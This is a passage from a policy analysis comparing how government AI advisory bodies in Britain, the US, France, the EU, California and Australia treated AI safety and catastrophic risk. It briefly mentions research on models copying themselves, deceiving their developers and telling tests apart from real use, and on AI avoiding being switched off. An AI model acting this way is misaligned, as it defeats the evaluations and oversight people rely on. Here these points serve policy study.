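Newer reports could change the totals. In a draft report, the Maine AI Task Force (2025) called for planning now so that the state would not be left behind. The Mississippi AIR Task Force (2026) reported on AI regulation in January. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced a final report that brought the state task force's recommendations to eleven. It said they aimed to balance innovation with protections for civil rights, consumers and workers, much the same balance that most of the 18 committees sought.

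### Counts of national strategies

Comparable counts of advisory reports from other countries are scarce. The federal documents come from a collection of about 1,000 that is mostly American, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*. Researchers have counted national AI strategies instead. Governments write these, so they are not independent advice, but they show which aims governments list together.

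The largest recent count is by Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched 205 countries, found that 95 had a strategy, and kept 74 strategies that were public and in English. After a first reading, they made a list of goals, approaches and principles to code for, then reread each strategy and copied out the passage that justified each code.

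| Element | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

By the same arithmetic as for the states, at least 53 of the 74 strategies include both ethical use and the ambition to lead. Ethical language is so common that it barely distinguishes one country from another. Faveri and Bhasin found much less agreement on commitments that would give that language substance, such as human rights or public consultation, and they warn of "ethics washing".

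The study has no code for catastrophic risk and leaves AI safety frameworks to future work. Governments published 51 of the 74 strategies in 2022 or earlier, so even with such a code, a low count might have reflected the strategies' dates more than the countries themselves.

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read the strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union in full and rated each one's tone, its emphasis on development and the prominence of safety and risk. Every country scored high on development. On safety, two scored high, four medium-high, one medium and six low.

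An aim that all 13 countries share cannot explain why their attention to safety differs. This is a warning against reading too much into growth language, which may be close to universal. Tone does vary, and it goes with safety to some extent:

| Tone of the strategy | Medium or higher on safety | Low on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 1 | 3 |
| Instrumental (AI as a tool that needs management) | 4 | 3 |
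| Cautious | 2 | 0 |

The pattern is weak evidence about purpose, because Iluobe and Selvan judged tone and safety from the same documents, and a strategy that discusses risk at length will sound cautious. The safety issues governments discussed were also mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of increasingly capable frontier systems, even in high-scoring countries.

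They also rated 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African governments and the African Union. Ethiopia scored medium-high on safety in its strategy but low in its speeches, and Nigeria scored high in its strategy but medium in its speeches. So a government can seem more or less concerned about risk depending on which documents a researcher counts.

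## What have bodies set up for growth and competitiveness said about safety?

Most of the state committees that wanted growth also wanted responsible governance, so their reports are weak evidence of what advisers do when growth clearly comes first. Four national exercises come closer to that case: the UK AI Council, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), the French Artificial Intelligence Commission and Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Their governments wanted a lead over rivals, a larger AI industry, or both. All four made at least one recommendation that bears on safety. The NSCAI, which talked most about winning, also went furthest in addressing mass harm, though the harm it had in mind was accidental nuclear war.

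### The UK AI Council and "negative perceptions"

The UK AI Council's aims included putting Britain "at the forefront" of AI and "tackling negative perceptions". Its *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021 to help ministers write a national strategy, still discusses some dangers fairly frankly but does not mention others.

Most of the council's 16 recommendations concern research money, skills, data and business adoption. The council opened with an estimate by the accountancy firm PwC that AI could raise British GDP by 10% in 2030, and it urged ministers to "double down" on their recent investments. Only the ninth recommendation is mainly about protecting people from AI. In it, the council called for public scrutiny of automated decisions and suggested a Public Interest Data Bill that would require openness about them, let the public comment and allow sanctions. Safety plays a smaller part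 in three others: the third (ambitious research programmes, one of which might develop methods for safe and explainable AI), the eighth (standards for governing data) and the tenth (a leading British role in AI governance).

In the text accompanying the list, the council also proposed an independent body to advise on risk assessments and ethical procedures. It cited evidence that automated public services especially endanger the human rights of the poorest people, and asked for independent ethics committees to examine such projects. It also wanted a network of "living laboratories", controlled physical settings where developers could test AI systems before using them elsewhere.

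The council told the government to plan for the next 10 to 50 years, but it never raised general AI, loss of control or mass harm from AI. The Roadmap mentions cyberattacks as something AI would help to detect. Catastrophic risk rates as absent on the attention scale. The council had access to people who worried about this risk. The outside experts it thanked included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for warning that people could lose control of advanced AI.

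Although the council aimed to tackle negative perceptions of AI, its Roadmap does not read like public relations. The council warned against "over-persuasive hype" as well as "misplaced fear", and favoured a permanent online academy, where people could discuss AI's risks and shortcomings, over a promotional campaign. It seems to have decided that the way to improve AI's reputation was to make the systems more accountable.

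A better explanation is that nobody had listed long-term danger as a topic for the council. The government's page *AI Council* gives three areas of focus (public understanding, skills and data-sharing), and recommendations four to nine follow them closely. But the members set their own yearly priorities, so they could have added the subject.

### A growth strategy that took general AI seriously

Eight months later, the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) covered many of the same topics. Ministers promised "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". They wanted more discoveries made and sold in Britain and as much growth as possible from AI. They credited the council with a central role in gathering the evidence.

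Unlike the council, the government also said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks but whose goals conflicted with theirs. Ministers conceded that general AI might seem like science fiction, but said concern about non-aligned systems was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". Their first priority remained the effects of existing systems.

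Two of the strategy's ten actions on governance dealt with the long term. The Office for AI, the unit responsible for AI policy across government, would coordinate an assessment of long-term safety and risks, including whether the civil service had enough technical expertise. The government would also work with defence and security officials and leading researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". New arrangements for monitoring AI safety were due within six months, and the work on catastrophic risk in a year or more.

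The strategy would reach the top step of the attention scale because it assigns work to a named office. But its commitments were modest: they required study and coordination and placed no limits on developers. Ministers had not yet decided whether AI needed its own rules, and one option they were considering was to remove existing rules.

The strategy discusses non-aligned AI and the Roadmap doesn't, although both appeared in 2021 under the same government and put growth first. The officials also overlapped, since the Office for AI published the strategy and served as the council's secretariat. The difference is therefore hard to explain by the year, the party in power or the host department.

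The strategy's third aim included protecting the public, so its mandate was closer to a mixed one. Ministers, unlike a council of outside experts, are also responsible for national security. Either difference might matter more than the strategy's growth language, which evidently did not stop officials from writing about general AI.

Ministers promised to "renew and strengthen" the council and expected it to hold the government to account for the strategy's actions, including the two on long-term risk. The council last met on 21 June 2023. By then the government was building the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.

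### The American commission and nuclear war

NSCAI's purpose was to advance AI for defence and security. Its staff saw this as a competitive task, and its *Letter from the Executive Director* describes the mission as keeping the country's advantage in AI. The commissioners unanimously approved their final report and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Eight of the report's 16 chapters come under the heading "Winning the Technology Competition" in the outline on the commission's web page, *The Final Report*.

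Two of the other eight deal mainly with AI that fails or makes a conflict worse. Together they contain 15 recommendations, nearly as many as the whole British Roadmap.

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* makes five recommendations. The first is that the United States declare publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, repeat this in the Defense Department's next review of nuclear policy, and press Russia and China for the same commitment. The commission also wanted talks with both countries about how AI might destabilise a crisis, and common standards with allies for developing and testing autonomous weapons. The last two recommendations are for research on ways to verify future arms control agreements and to keep autonomous weapons from spreading.

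The commission admitted that nobody could verify a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. It still thought the promise would help, because it saw the situation as a "classic prisoner's dilemma". A government may feel forced to hand launch decisions to fast machines if it believes its rivals are doing so, and has less reason to if it is confident they aren't.

Strictly, this is what game theorists call an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even when it is certain that the other will hold back, so reassurance would change nothing. The commission's argument therefore works only if no government wants automated launches for their own sake. The commission concedes in a footnote that some might, if their leaders trusted machines more than people to carry out a launch order, and that a political agreement would probably not change their minds.

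The commission rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, a stronger measure that many campaigners wanted. It believed that the Defense Department's existing procedures could ensure safe and lawful use. The Next Web (2021) quotes its view that any Russian or Chinese commitments to a ban "likely would be empty ones". The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts the commission's confidence in existing procedures with warnings from human rights and arms control groups that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to follow the laws of war.

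The commission accepted an unverifiable pledge about nuclear weapons but rejected an unverifiable ban on autonomous ones because the United States would give up nothing by making the pledge. The pledge restated existing American policy, whereas a ban would have taken away weapons from which the commission expected substantial military benefit.

The other ten recommendations, in NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, aim to make AI reliable enough for soldiers and intelligence officers to use. The commission asked for more research on security and robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. It said the government needed an entirely new type of testing, and that NIST should supply the standards. It also recommended that every agency critical to national security, and each of the armed services, appoint a full-time senior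 official for responsible AI, which only the Defense Department had at the time. The commission also made proposals on audits, a review mechanism for the riskiest systems, and policies to let individuals raise concerns about irresponsible development.

NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) said the breakthroughs needed for general AI were "decades away" and would have an enormous economic, social and security impact. It advised the United States not to shy away from "working to achieve" systems with more human-like abilities. The passage does not mention that people might lose control of such systems.

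The commission reaches the top step of the attention scale because it explained how AI could help set off a nuclear war and asked the US government to act. The law that created the commission required it to examine the risks of military use and ethical concerns, and it did so at length. The law did not list loss of control, and the commission said little about it. This suggests that a body's list of duties may predict which dangers it studies better than its purpose clause does.

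### The French commission

The French commission reported three years later, after the release of ChatGPT and four months after Britain announced its safety institute, so it could draw on a much larger debate about extreme risks. Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had created it in September 2023 to "help make France a country at the forefront of the AI revolution", according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a page by CASD, a French centre for secure access to research data. This competitiveness mandate uses almost the same words as the British council's. The commission gave the president 25 recommendations, seven of them priorities, on 13 March 2024, according to SCAI's *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024).

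The foreword, which France Alumni quotes, is deliberately calm, predicting "neither mass unemployment, nor automatic acceleration of growth". The contents page of the Artificial Intelligence Commission's English summary, *Our AI* (2024), lists a section on the "worrying weakness" of France and Europe alongside one called "Innovating to control our future". In this context, "control" seems to mean a country's control over its prospects rather than people's control over machines.

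The clearest safety proposal is also the most ambitious institution that any of the four exercises suggested. According to the newsletter Dr. AI, the commission wanted a World AI Organization to evaluate and oversee AI systems, alongside an international fund for AI in the public interest. Such an organisation could test for mass harm, but the proposal covers AI systems in general.

Other recommendations would loosen existing safeguards. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reports that the commission wanted to reform the mandate of France's data protection authority, drop some of the prior authorisations that researchers need to access health data, and shorten response times. The commission's report thus called for both world oversight of AI and lighter supervision of data in France. These positions are compatible if one believes that French procedures prevent little harm and cause a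 lot of delay.

A draft *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report* criticises the commission for dismissing the larger dangers. It calls the report a missed opportunity and says it disregarded the opinions of many AI experts "without providing any justification". The draft still has placeholders where the number of supporting experts and organisations should be, so it isn't evidence of how widely scientists shared the complaint. If the complaint is fair, the report scores no higher than "mentioned" on the attention scale, because the commission dismissed those experts' views without analysing them. The plan for a world organisation could justify a higher score only if that organisation's job included preventing mass harm.

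### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

A single adviser, Matt Clifford, wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan with a team of civil servants. In July 2024 the new Labour government asked Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare the 2023 AI safety summit, to work out how AI could raise economic growth and improve public services. His mandate was mainly about innovation and partly about competitiveness, since the plan also argued that Britain should have a stake in frontier AI companies.

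The plan, published on 13 January 2025, made 50 recommendations, and the government said it would take all of them forward. The best-known ones are about computing power, including a twentyfold expansion of publicly owned AI capacity by 2030 and special zones where developers could build data centres faster.

Four of the 50 recommendations concern safety. Clifford asked the government to keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, fund regulators to build up their knowledge of AI, include safe innovation in departments' guidance to regulators, and support assurance, which means checking whether AI systems work as their makers claim. Another recommendation works in the opposite direction, because every regulator would have to publish a yearly account of how it had enabled innovation and growth through AI but would have no equivalent duty to report the harm it had prevented.

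The plan gives little space to the dangers themselves. On a generous reading, it still reaches the top of the attention scale because it supports the institute, whose job included testing for help with weapons and for loss of control.

| Exercise | Date | Recommendations | Those on safety | Attention scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Council | January 2021 | 16 | 1 mainly, 3 in part | Absent |
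| NSCAI | March 2021 | Spread over 16 chapters | 15 in two chapters | Recommended on (nuclear escalation) |
| French commission | March 2024 | 25 | Chiefly a world AI organisation | Mentioned at most |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan | January 2025 | 50 | 4 | Recommended on (through the safety institute) |

Later reports don't consistently score higher. The two reports from early 2021 are at opposite ends of the scale, and the French report scores lower than the American one despite having three more years of evidence. Four cases are too few to establish a trend, but they count against the idea that growth bodies ignored catastrophic risk only because they reported early.

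### Why growth bodies recommended safety measures

Three of the four exercises defended at least some of their safety measures as a way to increase AI adoption. The UK AI Council made this argument most fully, writing that people would enjoy the full benefits of AI only if they had confidence in the technology and its regulation, so good governance was essential to uptake. NSCAI made the same case about government, arguing that if AI systems keep failing in unexpected ways, commanders will not adopt them and Congress will stop funding them. Clifford's plan justified assurance tools partly on the grounds that they would increase trust and adoption.

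The argument from public trust can support demanding rules. The council's idea of enforceable sanctions for misuse of automated decisions is stronger than much of what risk-minded state committees proposed. But the argument works best for harms that the public notices. A biased benefits system makes the news and puts people off AI. The risk that a future model might help someone make a pathogen doesn't affect anyone's willingness to buy software until it happens, so a body that reasons only from trust has no particular reason to raise it. This is consistent with the Roadmap, which addresses opaque decisions and data abuse but doesn't mention mass harm.

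Security concerns give a growth body a reason to consider rarer and worse events. NSCAI considered nuclear escalation because its job was defence, and military planners routinely prepare for unlikely disasters. In the British strategy, ministers also said that central government would work with the security services to consider both narrow and "more general AI as a top-level security issue", and they promised to use investment-screening powers against a small number of worrying actors. Both argued for safety as a way to protect the country, whether or not it helps anyone sell AI.

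Rivalry with China is the least reliable of these reasons, though it did lead NSCAI to some safeguards. The commission devoted a chapter to privacy, civil liberties and civil rights, arguing that the United States should offer an alternative to "techno-authoritarian governance". It also contrasted rigorous American weapons testing with that of competitors, finding little evidence that they had equivalent procedures.

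The same rivalry can lead advisers to recommend speed. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the relationship between the two countries, made 32 recommendations. The first, as MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to general AI. NSCAI had refused to shy away from general AI when it thought the technology was decades off, but the U.S.-China commission wanted the United States to get there first. A competitiveness mandate seems to allow advisers to recommend either caution or speed, and their choice may depend on whether they see an accident or a Chinese lead as the greater threat.

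### The case for leaving risk to someone else

Defenders of growth mandates can accept that AI may be harmful and still argue that a government needs separate advice on separate questions, and that a council asked about skills and investment should not advise on bioweapons. Its members probably lack the expertise, and a few vague paragraphs on extinction might do more harm than saying nothing. A specialist body can run the tests and show its evidence. On this view, the omissions in the Roadmap reflect a sensible division of labour.

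The argument that a growth body can leave safety to another body holds only if the other body covers the risks. In January 2021 Britain had a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to examine the trustworthy use of data and AI, and the council drew on its work, but nobody had the job of advising on mass harm. In its strategy that September, the government promised to assess long-term risk, and more than two years later it set up an institute that could test for it. The council's silence therefore left a gap. By January 2025 the division of labour existed, so Clifford could address the gravest risks by asking the government to keep funding the people who studied them. France had no safety institute when its commission reported in March 2024, so the commission's proposal for a new international organisation had to cover more.

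A second defence is that delay also puts people at risk. In its draft, NSCAI argued that machine-speed attacks would overwhelm human defenders, so facing them without AI would be "an invitation to disaster". It also argued that outdated equipment would leave soldiers more exposed and that a slow start would "push all of the risk onto the next generation of Americans". But the commission warned against haste, quoting a basketball coach's motto, "be quick, but don't hurry", because moving too fast could damage public confidence if systems failed.

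The French commission warned that inaction would mean giving up "significant economic and social gains" and risking a historic loss of standing, according to Campus France, the state agency that promotes French higher education abroad. It weighed these losses against the cost of its plan, €5 billion a year for five years, or about 0.3% of public spending. The proposal on health data also takes the harm of delay into account, because a treatment may be delayed when a researcher waits months for permission.

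Slow adoption causes real losses, but growth bodies are better placed to estimate those losses than the harm AI might do. The Roadmap gives a figure for the GDP that AI might add but none for the damage it might do, partly because the damage is much harder to estimate. A country that adopts AI two years late loses two years of benefits and can often catch up later, while the damage from a nuclear exchange set off by a faulty system would be permanent. A rival's military lead might be permanent too, which is why NSCAI saw delay as more dangerous than a business adviser would.

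Having separate bodies for growth and safety also leaves the trade-off to whoever reads both sets of advice. The 2021 strategy suggests that ministers may handle this well, since officials took the council's growth proposals and added a concern the council had left out. Regulators are in a harder position because, if they follow the Action Plan, they must report every year on the growth they have enabled, while the safety institute that advises on the most serious risks cannot require anything of them.

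## What have bodies set up to examine risk recommended?

Bodies set up to promote growth can leave AI's dangers to specialist bodies only if the specialists study the right dangers. Since 2018 several governments have set up bodies to examine AI risk, but these bodies have defined risk quite differently. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce focused mainly on what the most advanced models might be able to do. The European Union's expert group focused mainly on how AI systems might affect people's rights, and Australia's on uses of AI where a mistake could seriously harm someone. The British taskforce's focus led it almost automatically to write about weapons and loss of control, while the other two groups would have had to look beyond their main concerns to do so.

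### Risk as what the most advanced models can do

Before it became a risk body, the Frontier AI Taskforce had a mixed mandate that put growth first. When British ministers announced it in April 2023, they called it the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, it was to build "sovereign" national capabilities, spread the use of these models through the economy and make Britain globally competitive in them. The initial £100 million would fund infrastructure and AI for public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. Ministers also wanted the models to be safe, largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

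Over the next five months the emphasis shifted toward safety. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair and made safety research a key focus ahead of the AI safety summit that Britain would host later that year (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). On 7 September the taskforce took its new name, and Hogarth described its mission as building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". On 19 September ministers were still promising that the taskforce would strengthen British AI capability and find uses for frontier models in public services (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). It dropped these older aims only in November, when it became the AI Safety Institute.

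The taskforce's advice is in two short progress reports. In the first, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for dangerous abilities, because otherwise AI companies would be marking their own homework. In the second, published just before the summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called for independent assessment of new models both before and after release. In both, it reasoned briefly that a model that writes software nearly as well as an expert could make cyberattacks worse, and one that is good at biology could worsen biological threats.

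Most of the taskforce's analysis was in its research programme. The taskforce worked with ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt. It worked on cyberattacks with the security firm Trail of Bits, and on loss of human control with Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. At the summit, the taskforce's researchers were to give ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

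The call for independent assessment rates as "analysed" on the attention scale, just short of the top step, because neither report names who must carry it out, though the taskforce plainly had itself in mind. NSCAI and the AI Opportunities Action Plan, both written to promote growth or competitiveness, scored higher. This is a quirk of the scale, which gives higher scores to advisers who tell another body to act, whereas ministers had already given this job to the taskforce itself.

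Hogarth had to defend the focus on national security almost at once. At a House of Lords hearing in September, Baroness Harding pointed out that the taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, whereas a philosopher, Mary Warnock, had led Britain's inquiry into embryo research. Hogarth replied that the taskforce was eleven weeks old, that more members would join and that the national security problems were urgent (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The taskforce was paying more attention to social harms than its board's membership suggested. Days before the hearing, it had announced a partnership to develop tests of models' social effects, and in October it recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms. But Hogarth had built the programme around security, and this work was added to it.

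### California's working group and SB 53

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the strictest bill on frontier AI risk. It would have imposed duties on developers, the companies that supply their computing power, and auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom then asked a group of experts to help the state develop workable guardrails, based on an empirical analysis of frontier models' capabilities and risks. This is a mandate to examine risk, although the word "workable" seems to reflect his objections to the bill.

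Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The group wanted developers to disclose more about how they build and test their models. It also favoured protecting outside experts who evaluate those models from lawsuits, protecting whistleblowers and creating a system for reporting incidents.

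The working group wrote that the evidence that models could help novices with biological and other weapons had grown since its March draft, as had the evidence on loss of control. It also argued that a government need not wait for a disaster before acting, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without watching one explode. The group declined to argue for or against any particular bill, but it addressed its advice on catastrophic risk to the state's policymakers, so that advice reaches the top of the attention scale.

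Lawmakers used much of the report. Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, was sponsoring a lighter bill, SB 53. In July 2025, weeks after the report came out, legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the final version requires developers only to disclose whether they used a third party. The law, which Newsom signed in September, also requires them to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe, and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

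California weakened the recommendation that would have let outsiders check the companies. CSIS found the same pattern in other states, where legislatures have passed modest bills that resemble what the leading developers already do, while more demanding bills have failed. Illinois is a partial exception because its new law requires third-party evaluation. The July amendment is the best sign of the working group's own influence. Much of the rest might have happened anyway, since Wiener needed a bill that the governor would sign.

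CSIS also shows how much a statute's definition of risk matters. All the American state bills it compared cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they count a harm as catastrophic only above a high threshold, typically 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The European rules on general-purpose AI also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. This broader definition of risk has a longer history in EU policy.

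### Risk as harm to rights

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence worked from 2018 to 2020 and had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The Commission asked it to write ethics guidelines and to recommend policy and investment, within a European strategy that also aimed to help the EU compete globally. Its mandate was therefore mixed, but its first and best-known work was about harm.

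*Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the group presented in April 2019, sets seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. "Safety" here means that a system works reliably, resists attack and has a fallback plan if something goes wrong. A hospital could apply all seven requirements to a diagnostic tool, but they are much less useful for judging whether a future model might escape its operators' control.

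The members did discuss that question but disagreed, as they acknowledged in a note to the section on critical concerns in their December 2018 draft. One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, wrote about the dispute in *Der Tagesspiegel* when the final version came out. He and a colleague had spent months drafting "red lines", things that Europe should never allow to be done with AI. They included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand and control. According to Metzinger, the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed, and industry members then insisted on removing the term "red lines" as well. Metzinger called the result "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", and complained that it ignored long-term risks.

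This is one participant's account, and the last complaint is slightly too strong, because the published guidelines do have a short passage on longer-term concerns. The group treated these as hypothetical but thought their possible impact justified regular assessment. According to a footnote, some people would include artificial general intelligence or superintelligence among these concerns, while many others consider both unrealistic. The passage rates as "mentioned" on the attention scale because it doesn't explain how the harm could happen or who should do the assessing.

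In its policy recommendations of June 2019, which it wrote for governments rather than developers, the same group brought back some of the red lines, including a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. Its members had changed little in the two months since its voluntary guidelines, which suggests that the task influenced the advice. Voluntary guidelines have to appeal to the companies that will use them, whereas a group advising legislators can simply ask for a prohibition. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits certain kinds of social scoring.

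The group's low score on catastrophic risk is more likely due to the need for 52 people to agree on one text than to the date, 2019, well before ChatGPT. A draft had covered the subject, and the members shortened that part. They already agreed that privacy matters, but on superintelligence they could agree only that people disagreed.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), a standing committee of the Commission, has a much wider purpose. It gives independent ethics advice and policy recommendations, on request or on its own initiative. Besides AI, it has written on solar radiation modification and will soon turn to ultra-processed foods. Catastrophic risk is not a stated part of its purpose, but its November 2026 advice on AI was closer to the debate about frontier AI than the expert group's guidelines were.

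The Ethics Advice Mechanism and the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued *The next phase of artificial intelligence* as a joint statement rather than a formal opinion. It argues that AI presents distinctive challenges and that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". It recommends that the Commission keep existing law intact and enforce the AI Act, with safety and security as "absolute prerequisites" for development. Low-risk uses could move ahead quickly, but systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse would need stronger testing and human oversight. Europe would also build its own capacity to evaluate models, independently of the mostly foreign companies that develop them, and would learn from incidents and near misses.

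The abstract doesn't name weapons or loss of control, but it describes highly autonomous systems whose deployment is hard to reverse. That comes close to loss of control, so it is fair to say the abstract at least mentions that risk. The European advisers' recommendation on evaluation capacity is close to what the British taskforce asked for three years earlier, though the advisers defend it partly on grounds of technological sovereignty.

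It is unclear why the ethics group moved in this direction. Its earlier statement, published in September 2026, was on the combination of AI with brain data and centred on fundamental rights, democratic accountability and the public interest, according to the announcement *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026). The group's mandate did not change between the two statements, but the subject did, and the chief scientists signed only the second. Either difference could account for the new emphasis on safety and security.

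The phrase "human agency" in the advisers' title reflects the older concern with rights. In *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the non-profit institute DG Humana asks whose agency the advisers mean. Its invented example is a housing clerk who has forty minutes to check a computer's ranking of two hundred applicants. The clerk can move any name but cannot see how the tool produced its reasons, and the applicants cannot speak to the clerk in terms the tool would register. The clerk's review would satisfy a rule requiring human oversight, but the rule would protect almost nobody. The example also applies to catastrophic risk, because a person who supervises a very capable model with little time and little insight into its workings is in the same position.

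### Risk as a matter of where people use AI

In February 2024, Australia's government set up a twelve-member AI Expert Group for a few months to advise on testing, transparency and accountability measures for AI in legitimate but high-risk settings. The group's mandate was purely about risk, but it covered uses that the government already accepted as legitimate, such as screening job applicants or helping to diagnose patients. The government had already said that it wanted low-risk AI to develop largely without interference.

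The group's advice fed into a proposals paper that the industry department published that September. The department proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. It offered three ways to make them law: amending existing statutes one by one, passing a framework law that would adjust them together, or passing a single AI act. The guardrails would also have covered the most capable general-purpose models because, the department reasoned, nobody can foresee all their uses. That clause could have brought in catastrophic risk indirectly. The group's advice reached the public through the department's paper, so the group has no report of its own to place on the attention scale.

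The guardrails never became law. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic performance, recommended pausing them until officials had checked whether existing laws left any gaps. That December the government's National AI Plan dropped the proposal for separate mandatory rules and relied on existing laws and regulators, supported by a new safety institute. The minister responsible had changed, but Labor was in power throughout, so a change of party cannot explain the reversal.

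The Productivity Commission, which has an economic remit, opposed measures that grew out of the work of a body with a risk remit, and the government sided with the Commission. The Commission had a serious point, because Australian consumer, privacy and discrimination law already applies to AI. Its argument is weaker for general-purpose models, because no existing regulator was responsible for testing whether they could help with weapons.

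### A report that may analyse but not advise

The International AI Safety Report covers catastrophic risk in more depth than any of the others, but its writers are not supposed to make recommendations. World leaders at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit requested it as a shared evidence base. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. They state that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular approach to regulation.

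The second edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's scientific panel. The first had also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. In the second, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks and loss of control take up about 22 of the 52 pages in the chapter on risks, though the chapter still has sections on jobs and human autonomy.

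The report is rated "analysed" because its terms allow it to present evidence but not to recommend that governments require anything. It can state that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests had not ruled out that the models could help novices make biological weapons. It can also state that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities.

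In practice, findings are hard to separate from recommendations. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from a sustainable development institute, describes the report as recommending several layers of safeguards. Bengio and colleagues would probably call this a finding about what works. But a regulator who reads that several imperfect safeguards work better together than one alone has learned what to ask for, so the rule against recommendations mainly affects who takes responsibility for the request.

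| Body | What "risk" meant | Main advice | Attention scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023 | Dangerous abilities of frontier models | Independent tests before and after release | Analysed |
| California working group, 2025 | Severe harm from frontier models | Disclosure and outside evaluation | Recommended on |
| EU High-Level Expert Group, 2019 | Harm to rights and trust | Seven requirements, then a ban on mass scoring | Mentioned |
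| EGE and Chief Scientific Advisors, 2026 | Threats to rights, security and human agency | Enforce the law, match pace to risk, evaluate independently | At least mentioned |
| Australian AI Expert Group, 2024 | Harm in high-risk settings | Fed into ten proposed guardrails | No separate report |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Emerging risks at the frontier | None, by design | Analysed |

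The two bodies that scored lowest had the broadest idea of harm. Timing may explain part of this, since the expert group's guidelines are the only document here from before ChatGPT. But timing does not explain why the ethics advisers were less explicit in their November 2026 abstract than the taskforce was in 2023.

### Do risk bodies find risk because they were created to?

A sceptic can explain all of these warnings without supposing that AI is dangerous. People who work for a risk body depend on concern about risk for their budgets and reputations, and those who apply to join one are usually worried already. On this view, a risk mandate produces alarm much as a growth mandate produces enthusiasm, so a minister can learn little from either reaction about AI's actual risks and benefits.

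Parts of the British record support this. Hogarth admitted that the taskforce could not match company salaries and competed for researchers "on mission", which will have attracted people who believed in that mission. The taskforce also hoped that its summit demonstrations would raise awareness of frontier risk, which is in tension with measuring that risk neutrally. When ministers turned the taskforce into an institute, they promised funding for the rest of the decade on condition that it could show a continuing need for the money, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A safety body that found little danger would have struggled to meet that condition. Hogarth's conflict-of-interest agreement, which included selling personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them, did not address this incentive.

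Several advisers asked about risk have played it down, though, which would be unlikely if the mandate alone produced the alarm. The UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for its 2023 paper *Future risks of frontier AI*. The office concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, but that many experts thought one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, AI would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. The experts' estimates of when general AI might arrive ranged from 2025 to never, and the office noted that many of those who predicted it would arrive soon had a commercial interest in it.

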